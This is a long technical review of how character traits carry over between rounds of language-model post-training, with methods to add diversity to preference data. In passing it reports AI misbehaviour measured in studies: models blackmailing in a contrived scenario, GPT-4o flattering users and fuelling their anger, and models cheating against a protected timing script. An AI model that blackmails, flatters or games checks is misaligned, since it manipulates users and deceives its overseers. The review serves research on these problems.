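- Safety tests measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones.
- In a coding task, the models had to speed up an algorithm, and the judge counted how often they cheated against a timing script they were not allowed to edit.
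- The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and had judge models look for various behaviours.

The SFT-only and production models gave "remarkably similar" results, which the team had not expected. Google DeepMind warns against extending the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. OLMo 3's sycophancy rose sharply during DPO, which supports the first warning. However, *Value Drifts* also found that SFT set most of a model's stances and that ordinary preference data changed them little.

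The comparison on user prompts may exaggerate the similarity. The team notes that many of the behaviours its judges flagged there were probably false alarms. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of one model's answers and 0.2% of the other's, and the judge wrongly flags another 1% of both, the measured rates are 1.1% and 1.2%, which obscures the twofold difference.

Even if the similarity is real, reinforcement learning may still have been able to change these traits. The later stages may have rewarded other things, in which case the theory predicts that the traits would stay the same. SFT data can also contain answers from an earlier model that had been through reinforcement learning. A behaviour learned from those answers would seem to come from SFT in the next model, even though a reward originally produced it.

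### Traits that survived filtering

If SFT is the source of an unwanted trait, an obvious remedy is to remove the examples that display it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that SFT-only Gemini had and other models lacked:

- Negative emotion, which a judge scored from 0 to 10 after the user had repeatedly told the model that it was wrong.
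- Date confusion, meaning that the model doubted it was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year. The test used 800 prompts.
- Blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity and a motive.

To trace the traits, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was the original OLMo data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

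A model trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro showed both date confusion and blackmail. A model trained from the same pretrained weights on the same prompts, but with answers from the OLMo data, showed less of both. Results with Kimi and GLM were similar, and students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher. The match was loose, with teachers more confused about dates than their students but less likely to blackmail.

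Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. Some of the negative emotion may come from pretraining, because the OLMo base model showed significantly less of it than the Gemini base model after training on the same OLMo data.

The team had listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The table shows how the experiments bear on each.

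| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| Unrelated answers carry hidden traces of the teacher (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, because this effect needs teacher and student to share initial weights, and these did not |
| The data identifies the model as Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character learned in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
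| The remaining data still implies a character that would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, so no SFT data could prevent it | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, because other teachers' answers prevented them |

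The researchers next changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or OLMo answer mentioned a date. Date confusion disappeared when they used OLMo answers for these prompts and Gemini answers for the rest, and returned when they swapped the two. Changing the answers to the 540 prompts on which either model role-played had the same effect on blackmail, perhaps because a model that readily role-plays will also take on the role of a blackmailer.

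Deleting those prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because deletion removes examples of the trait but, unlike replacing the answers, does not show the model another way to behave, so the model generalises from the remaining Gemini answers.

Blackmail was especially easy to introduce. Using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts where either model refused, under 1% of the mixture, was enough to raise the blackmail rate. Almost every other change to the mixture also affected the rate, so the role-play explanation is probably incomplete. OLMo 3 is a poor example of a model that declines to blackmail, because it hardly ever recognised the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash trained on the OLMo data is a better example, because it recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions but was the least likely to act on it once recognised.

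Three of the team's hypotheses have "lock in" in their names, but they concern why SFT data produces a trait in the first place. Every run started from a pretrained model not yet tuned into an assistant. No run tried to train a strong tendency to blackmail out of a finished Gemini, so the experiments provide little evidence about lock-in in the sense of resistance to later correction. They show that a trait can pass from model to model through data that looks clean.

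This is relevant to OpenAI's remedy for the goblin mentions. A filter for the word "goblin" would have missed mentions of raccoons, and a filter for all known creatures would still leave the playful answers that went with them. Replacing those answers with plainer ones might work better than deleting them. OpenAI's case is more favourable than Gemini's, though, because OpenAI also removed the reward.

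### The GPT-4o update that lasted four days

An assistant's character can also change abruptly. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had judged this unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

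OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreement. The company believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in how rewards are weighted can be enough to reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward rates a plain answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. The plain answer leads by 0.5 points if user ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer leads by 0.25 if they make up 50%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first mixture multiplies the odds of a plain answer by about 148, and the second divides them by about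 12.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

At least four major updates preceded this one, since OpenAI counts five to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. A change in the rewards still altered the model's character, which counts against the idea that character hardens as updates accumulate. This may be weak evidence, however, because OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. If every update starts there, earlier updates leave nothing in the weights that could limit the effect of a later one.

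The speed of the recovery is not evidence about lock-in, because OpenAI restored the old weights, which works no matter how hard the new ones are to retrain. A better test would have been to continue training the flattering model with a reward against flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Measuring the same model before and after such training would show how hard the trait was to remove.

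### One test on successive versions

Outside researchers can avoid relying on a company's account by giving the same test to each version it releases. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using pairs of prompts about matching subjects on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism. They asked each model to argue for and against each subject.

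A judge model, GPT-5.5, gave two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the model's language and framing are equally favourable to both sides. Helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the individual answers, so a model that hedges on everything scores badly even if it hedges evenly. The table shows the results for two product lines in order of version.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
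|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 3 | 30.4% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4 | 26.8% | 74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37.4% | 82.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Sentiment consistency barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, then rose by 15 points in GPT-5 and fell by 11 in GPT-5.1. Helpfulness dropped by 36 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but had recovered most of that by GPT-5.5. The Grok models' scores also went up and down. These results show no sign of a product line settling on one way of handling political requests.

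Some of the change in scores could come from the wording of the test. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% on sentiment consistency when asked to "argue" a position but 18% when asked to "tell me" how good or bad something was. The scores also don't measure which side a model favours, so a product line could switch from favouring the left to favouring the right without its score changing, or become more or less consistent while keeping the same political leaning.

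Phan and colleagues also tried to train the asymmetry out of a finished model, Qwen3-14B, using GRPO with about 500 prompts for each score. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any commercial model they tested. GRPO had failed to reverse Liu and colleagues' most extreme survey models, probably because those models never sampled the opposing option. In this experiment, the model wrote free text and the judges gave graded scores, so most groups of answers would have contained a better one to reinforce.

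The model's political leaning changed less. On a scale built from the simulated policy preferences of American politicians, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. The training rewarded balanced and helpful answers rather than any particular policy, so the remaining lean is at most a trait that persisted.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two Grok releases using a scripted conversation about abortion with simulated users of different political identities. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and to the first message that pressed it for one. Grok 4.3, tested with the same script and judge in July, differed in which users it gave a position to. The comparison was possible only because the earlier conversations had been saved. They predate the study's registered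 plan, so the result is exploratory.

Older comparisons relied on questionnaires, which record only how a model describes itself. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave both models the Political Compass and a 50-item personality test, and prompted them to reply only with one of the options.

Newer tests evaluate the writing itself. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes AA-PersonalityBench, which has judges rate 30 personality traits and measures 21 characteristics of how a model communicates. Running it on every release would show which traits tend to change together. Any conclusion about the traits' origin would also require information about how each version was trained.

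### Why a shared trait need not be an inherited one

Two versions of a product can resemble each other because the same people, or people with the same tastes, judged both. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits human feedback rewards. Their strength score, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplies the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of choices by the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ on the trait. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, while concision scored −0.09.

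In another dataset, two groups of experts, two groups of non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all favoured verbose answers, with scores between 0.30 and 0.38. A company could therefore start from a new base model, reuse none of its old weights or answers, and still end up with a verbose assistant. The trait would seem to have carried over from earlier versions, even though each round of tuning had taught it again.

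Differences between versions are just as ambiguous. A new release may change the base model, SFT data, rewards and system prompt all at once, and outsiders usually can't vary one without the others. If a trait vanishes, training may have removed it, or the company may have suppressed it by adding a sentence to the system prompt, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that the provider could redirect to updated versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) simulates groups of cooperating models.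 The rate at which the models gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model name had not changed.

Pinning the checkpoint does not fully solve this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from one pinned checkpoint in June and August. One component of the bias had halved, another was unchanged, and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary decisions. The study attributes such changes to the software that serves the model, which users cannot see or control. A comparison of two releases should therefore test each one several times to measure how much a single release varies.

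Comparing effects instead of levels also helps. In the simulated groups, giving rates drifted, but a bad report about the current partner still reduced giving and a report about a third party still did not. A researcher tracking flattery could measure how much more a model praises a plan when the user says they wrote it. A change in the serving software that made every answer warmer would affect this difference less than the overall level of praise.

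Companies also decide which episodes outsiders hear about. OpenAI explained the goblins and the flattering update after users had noticed both. Traits that a company corrected before release, or that nobody noticed, would leave no public record. The known cases therefore can't show how often an early trait carries over, or how often ordinary training removes one.

A developer could test directly whether reused answers carry traits between versions by training two copies of the same base model, one on SFT answers from the previous version and the other on an unrelated model's answers to the same prompts. If a trait appeared only in the first copy, the reused answers would be responsible. The developer could then train that copy against the trait in an ordinary preference round to test whether the trait is hard to train away.

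## Adding diversity to the preference data and the objective

A preference round can't correct a trait if every answer the judges see has it. One group of remedies therefore adds variety, either by changing which answers the judges compare and which comparisons the model trains on, or by changing the objective so that the model keeps producing rare answers. Most of these methods were designed to fix repetitive stories or repeated failed solutions, so how much they help with character depends on which kind of variety they preserve and whether it lasts over several rounds.

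### Asking one model for different values

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently, which can give annotators little choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed this using two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. When 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers to everyday prompts, their preferences spread widely along both dimensions, but the English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that reflected survival values.

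Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values. If every answer has the same chance of being traditional, 15% coverage in sets of four implies a chance of about 4%, so reaching 60% coverage would take about 23 independent samples. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by telling the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, which also raised coverage of survival values to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a second answer of that kind less likely.

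They then tested whether the extra variety changes what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, the study of differing preferences, and prepared three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from the same Llama model. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that expressed it more strongly. The researchers trained two Llama chat models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO. With independently sampled candidates, even from 21 models, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, close to chance. With varied candidates, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

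This is good evidence that poor sampling alone can keep a model's stance from changing. The models' default values came from their developers' earlier tuning but shifted within one round once the comparisons included alternatives. Varied candidates also made it easier to strengthen values the models already favoured. A model learns nothing about secularism from a choice between two equally secular answers, a problem that *Value Drifts* calls a small value gap.

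The win rates show only that a model moved towards a value, so a model trained on traditional choices may still have been secular overall. The same judge both labelled the training data and scored the results. Because the scores cover only values, they don't show whether general quality fell.

Zhang and colleagues used varied sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. Including the ordinary answer lets annotators reject the model's default directly. It should also reduce the squeezing effect in DPO, where lowering the probability of an already rare answer can make the default more likely.

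### When outside answers help more than the model's own

Other models can also supply varied candidates, but the policy then trains on text it would rarely write itself. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of DPO with every ordering of on-policy and outside data. The outside answers came from UltraFeedback, and the same preference model labelled all the comparisons. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

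| Round one | Round two | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which Meta had already tuned extensively, improved most when trained on its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr, which started from SFT alone, did best when trained on outside answers in the first round and its own in the second. It scored 14 points lower when trained on its own answers in both rounds. A weak model can therefore end up much worse if it trains only on its own answers at the start.

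Zephyr finished 11 points lower when it trained on its own answers first and outside answers second than when it trained in the reverse order. The first round didn't lock the model in, because outside answers in round two still raised its win rate by 8.5 points. The gap could exist because a model's own answers are more useful once they have improved, rather than because the first round did lasting damage.

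Sun and colleagues propose that models need variety early in preference tuning and quality later. To separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of who wrote the answers, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start, training on the Llama answers added 5.4 points and training on UltraFeedback added 12.7. After one round on UltraFeedback, training on the Llama answers added 8.6 points, while more training on UltraFeedback added only 3.0. These results fit the proposal, but more varied answers probably also differ more in quality, which would make the preferences easier to learn.

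They also offer a test for when to switch from outside answers to the policy's own. A preference model compares the two, and the developer switches once the policy's answers win more than half the comparisons. Zephyr's answers won 40% before training and 66% after a round on outside data. The test was wrong after a round on Zephyr's own answers, when its answers won 58% of comparisons but outside data still helped more.

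This test could be harmful for character. If the preference model scores effusive answers higher, a policy passes the test by becoming effusive, and the developer then stops supplying plain answers just as the policy stops producing them.

### Choosing a pair from five answers

Training may not use a plain answer even when the candidates include one. Iterative DPO commonly pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one and ignores the rest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how this pair is chosen. Its method, DivPO, uses a rare good answer as the preferred response and a common bad one as the rejected response.

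Suppose a policy writes five answers to the question about a job in another city. Each answer's surprise score is its negative log-probability per token, so a higher score means a rarer answer.

| Answer | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| A. Congratulates the user, then discusses salary | 10 | 0.8 |
| B. Congratulates the user, then suggests a visit | 9 | 0.9 |
| C. Asks what the user would be leaving | 8 | 1.6 |
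| D. Congratulates the user and stops | 2 | 0.7 |
| E. Mocks the user for asking | 0 | 2.1 |

A threshold $\rho$, set as a share of the range between the lowest and highest rewards, determines which answers count as good or bad. At 30%, answers scoring at least 7 are good (A, B and C) and answers scoring at most 3 are bad (D and E). Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer A to E and so reinforce congratulation. From the same five answers, DivPO picks C, the most surprising good answer, and D, the least surprising bad one, so the model learns to prefer a plain question to empty praise. Rejecting a common answer like D should also cause less squeezing than rejecting a rare one like E.

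The threshold sets how much reward the developer will give up for rarity. If answer C had a reward of 6, it would fall outside the good group and B would replace it. At $\rho = 0$ the method is identical to DPO, and at 50% every answer is eligible. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes another way to select pairs for diversity while controlling for length. Its reimplementation of DivPO replaces the threshold with the top and bottom quarters of the reward scores. This fixes the number of eligible answers, whereas a threshold on the reward range can admit many or only one.

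DivPO still depends on the policy writing an answer like C, so it can't recover a kind of answer that has become too rare to appear among the candidates.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model invented a person's first name, birthplace and occupation, and they counted the distinct values in 10,000 answers. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Averaged over the three attributes, 24% of its values were distinct. DPO on a fixed set of answers reduced this share to 20%, and online DPO, which drew new pairs from the current policy at every step, reduced it to 9%. DivPO raised it to 45% with fixed answers and 54% online. A reward model scored the online DivPO and online DPO answers about equally.

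The online result matters for repeated tuning because a policy that narrows also generates narrower training data. This probably explains why online DPO did worse than DPO on fixed answers. Choosing rare good answers reversed this. However, the experiment used a single prompt, and the best version selected answers by how rare their names, cities or jobs were, which is close to what the test measured. The answers also described fictional characters, so the experiment did not test the model's own persona.

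DivPO's diversity gains were smaller in longer texts. When asked to list five words for a story with a given title, the DivPO model produced 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model, and its lists scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. When the original Llama model expanded the lists into paragraphs, those based on DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words and scored 2% lower.

### Separating entropy from the reference model

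The objective can also protect rare answers directly. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, as its definition shows:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to escape the reference model therefore also weakens the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty for exaggerating majority preferences, give each term its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning:

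$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary objective. In the car-ban example, the model that maximizes this objective at $\beta = 0.1$ supports bans in 87% of answers. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers this share to 72%, and raising $\alpha$ to 1 lowers it to 55%.

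The new optimum is the ordinary one raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. This brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. The effect resembles raising the temperature over whole answers instead of single tokens, which is less likely to produce nonsense.

Its effect over several rounds could be larger. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, and we treat each stance as a single answer, the log-odds $\ell_t$ of support after round $t$ are

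$$\ell_t = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\ell_{t-1} + \frac{\Delta r_t}{\alpha}$$

where $\Delta r_t$ is the reward advantage of support in that round. With the ordinary objective, the policy keeps all of its earlier log-odds. With $\alpha = 2\beta$, it keeps half after each round, so only 3% of a first-round shift would remain after five more. Two copies with different early training would converge at the same rate if they then received the same rewards.

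But good traits would fade too. A model that is honest in 99% of its answers would be honest in only 64% after three rounds that rewarded neither honesty nor dishonesty. A developer would have to keep rewarding every good trait, or use a fixed reference model that has those traits.

Slocum and colleagues compared the method with DPO at various temperatures, using a single round of training on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In chat, it traded off diversity and quality better than raising the temperature did, on all nine combinations of three diversity and three quality measures. The next table shows the share of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) for which at least one sampled solution was correct, with $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$.

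| Problems | DPO, 1 sample | Soft, 1 sample | DPO, 128 samples | Soft, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Variety helped when the problem was hard and the model had many attempts, but users who ask only once would mostly get worse answers. Part of the benefit was available without retraining. When the researchers used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens far less likely than the most likely one, with both methods, DPO did best on the hard problems in this set, while Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems in a more difficult set.

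The team also tested political stances by having each model write 32 answers to each of the 60 Political Compass statements. A judge rated how far each answer agreed. At $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the ratings for a typical statement varied more than under DPO, and about as much as under DPO at a temperature of 1.4. The answers stayed readable, whereas the high-temperature DPO answers often broke down into fragments of code and foreign words.

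### Weighting rare solutions

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to coding agents in EntroPO, which sets the exponent on the reference model to about 0.91. If one correct fix is 100 times as common as another under the reference model, DPO leaves the ratio at 100 to 1, and EntroPO reduces it to 66 to 1. Ten rounds with a moving reference would reduce it to about 6 to 1 if both fixes always received equal rewards.

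They describe this as promoting variety among correct solutions, but the formula gives rare wrong answers the same relative boost, so the reward has to be strong enough to keep those answers unlikely. Adding a bonus for rarity to the reward flattens the reference model's distribution in the same way. If the bonus is $\lambda$ times the negative log-probability under the reference model, the ordinary optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\lambda/\beta}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

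EntroPO produced more varied attempts at the same software problem than a version of DPO for multi-step tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86 rather than 0.91. A 30-billion-parameter model solved more problems with EntroPO even when it had only one attempt, so the added variety did not visibly reduce accuracy there. EntroPO's advantage was larger when the model had up to 16 attempts. Yu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of attempts and left repeated rounds to future work, though they expect the entropy term might matter most in that setting.

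*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evens out the probabilities only among actions that succeed, to avoid making failures more likely. The method takes an agent's successful run, returns to a point partway through it, and has a larger model propose other actions. The larger model then continues from each one to the end to see whether it works.

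Each successful alternative gets a target probability proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. For example, if the reference model chooses one successful alternative 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their targets are 75% and 25%. Comparisons between successes and failures use the ordinary DPO loss.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of grid-world puzzles and a simulated online shop. The new method averaged 76% success and 0.40 distinct successful routes per attempt, compared with 68% and 0.31 for DPO. Part of the difference in routes comes from the higher success rate, because a failed attempt can't add a route. Dividing average routes per attempt by average success gives about 0.53 distinct routes per success for the new method, 0.46 for DPO and 0.55 for the SFT model that both started from. The new method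 therefore seems to have kept variety that DPO lost, without adding any.

Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 also increased the number of routes per attempt to 0.39, and success fell by only one point. The advantage of Ko and colleagues' agent over this simple alternative is therefore almost entirely in its success rate. Two versions of DivPO, adapted to the same data, reached only 0.32 and 0.33 routes per attempt. The extra routes had some practical value. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in an otherwise successful puzzle run, their agent still finished 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO.

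The method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a conversation because the state is text. A developer could branch a chat at the point where the user objects to a correct answer and set target odds for several acceptable replies. Deciding which replies count as successful would be harder, since a change of character often involves disagreement about what counts as success.

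### A bonus for untried answers

All these methods favour answers that some model has already written. Exploration methods try to find good answers that the policy would otherwise miss. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds one term to online DPO, based on the principle of optimism, under which the learner assumes that an answer of uncertain value may be good and tries it.

The formula for the optimum suggests how a single term can do this. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and $\beta \log Z$ is the highest value that the objective can reach under that reward. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so we can set the average reward of the reference model's answers to zero. This gives

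$$\beta \log Z = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If two policies fit the comparisons equally well, the more optimistic one gives lower probability to the reference model's usual answers. A term that favours the more optimistic policy therefore moves probability to answers the reference model rarely gives, and new comparisons then show whether those answers are good.

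*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that, for KL-penalised problems with deterministic transitions, its algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy with a limited amount of data. Text generation has deterministic transitions because adding a token to a text has only one possible result, but an agent's use of a live website may not. The proof also requires "natural exploration conditions", which broadly ensure that the learner can judge the remaining answers after trying a manageable number of them.

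The guarantee rules out one form of premature convergence, in which the learner settles on a poor answer because nobody tried a better one. It does not ensure variety, because the optimal policy can itself be very narrow. Optimism also doesn't help much when judges' preferences change. If thousands of early comparisons showed that judges disliked plain answers, the learner has little uncertainty left about those answers, and so little reason to try them again after the developer changes the instructions.

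### No test of stances over several rounds

No study seems to have used any of these methods over several rounds and measured stances or personas. Sun and colleagues ran two rounds, and the online version of DivPO refreshed its pairs throughout training, but neither tested stance. Zhang and colleagues measured values or political stances after one round, as did Slocum and colleagues. The agent studies measured different solutions to the same task. The claim that added diversity would stop an early character from becoming fixed is therefore still a prediction.

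### Varied candidates, consistent assistant

A developer might reasonably object that a varied character is a defect. An assistant that supports car bans in 72% of its answers and opposes them in the rest will give different users opposite advice for no reason. It is also hard to trust an assistant that is caring one day and curt the next, or one that is honest only most of the time. Random stances may be a poor way to represent disagreement on contested questions, since a single answer can set out both sides. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's average scores clustered around the balanced answers, although many individuals leaned clearly one way.

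But the variety can stay in the training data. In the same researchers' experiments, a special instruction produced the varied candidates, and the comparisons then trained each model towards a single value. A developer could release a model as consistent as they like and still begin each new round by asking it for alternatives. DivPO and Soft Preference Learning suit this less well because they spread out the released policy's answers, although a lower temperature could restore some consistency.

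This arrangement works only if the model can write alternatives on request. Dierking and colleagues found that long SFT towards one side of a cultural value could remove this ability, though brief extra training restored it. A developer would need to check the candidates in every round and, if they all begin to sound alike, add answers from an older model or from people.

Annotators must also be willing to choose the alternatives. If they have grown used to effusive answers, they will probably reject a plain one, and training on that clearer contrast may make the model effusive faster than before.

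## Restarts, weight averaging and populations of models

Varied comparisons help only if the policy can still learn from them. Developers can also change the model itself by returning to earlier weights, moving the reference model, averaging several policies or training several models side by side. These remedies differ mainly in how much they keep from earlier rounds of tuning.

### What a restart keeps

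Restarting from the SFT model clears only the policy's weights. An effusive tone can still come back through anything else the developer keeps.

| What the developer keeps | How it can bring back an effusive tone | How to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser state | The first updates still lean towards effusive answers | Clear it, or wait a few dozen steps |
| Reference model | The KL penalty discourages plain answers | Use the SFT model as the reference |
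| Old comparisons | They still favour effusive answers | Drop them or give them less weight |
| Old reward model | It still gives effusive answers high scores | Retrain it on new judgements |
| Answers from the old policy | Annotators see few plain answers | Sample from other models too |

The optimiser state matters least. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of recent gradients, and at its standard setting less than 1% of a gradient's contribution is left after 50 steps. Its longer average of squared gradients affects the size of the updates, not their direction.

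Old comparisons can outweigh new ones when the data are pooled. Suppose annotators preferred effusive answers in 80% of comparisons over three rounds of 1,000. The developer then asks for plain answers, and annotators prefer those in 80% of a fourth round of 1,000. Effusive answers still win 65% of all 4,000 comparisons. If the SFT model gives effusive answers 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy for the pooled data gives them 99% of the time. The optimal policy for the fourth round alone would almost never give them. Each new comparison would need more than three times the weight of an old one for plain answers to win a majority of the weighted comparisons.

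*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a thorough kind of restart called periodic RLHF. After every 400 batches of comparisons, the reward model and the policy return to their starting weights and train on all the comparisons so far. The new policy then generates the answers for the next 400 batches. Only the old comparisons and each policy's influence on the next answers carry over, but that is enough that the restart would not have removed the effusive tone in the example.

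Combining old reward models has the same drawback. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their weights, and taking the lowest score. With small reward models, these methods did about as well as using only the latest one. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as pooling all the data. But if the simulated judge's preferences had changed between rounds, a low score from just one outdated reward model would have counted against a plain answer.

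### Why deep reinforcement learning uses resets

Resets are an established technique for agents that play video games or control simulated robots. These agents can train so heavily on their earliest experience that they fail to benefit from later experience. Nikishin and colleagues named this the primacy bias in 2022. They periodically reinitialised part or all of the agent's network while keeping its stored experience, and the agents usually recovered quickly and ended up performing better.

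They also found that a fresh agent could learn well from the experience a struggling agent had collected. The data was therefore good enough, and the problem was in the struggling agent's weights. In preference tuning, the data is often part of the problem too.

Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on thousands of small image-classification tasks in sequence. With standard methods, accuracy on each new task eventually fell to about that of a linear model. Continually reinitialising a few little-used units prevented the decline.

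If preference rounds had this effect on a language model, lock-in would be severe, because the model would learn every correction poorly. The available evidence mostly suggests they don't. A second round of SFT reversed even the most one-sided survey models that Liu and colleagues trained. Ji and colleagues found that safety training was easy to undo, and they called the reversal inverse alignment. A handful of preference rounds also disturbs a model much less than training on thousands of unrelated tasks.

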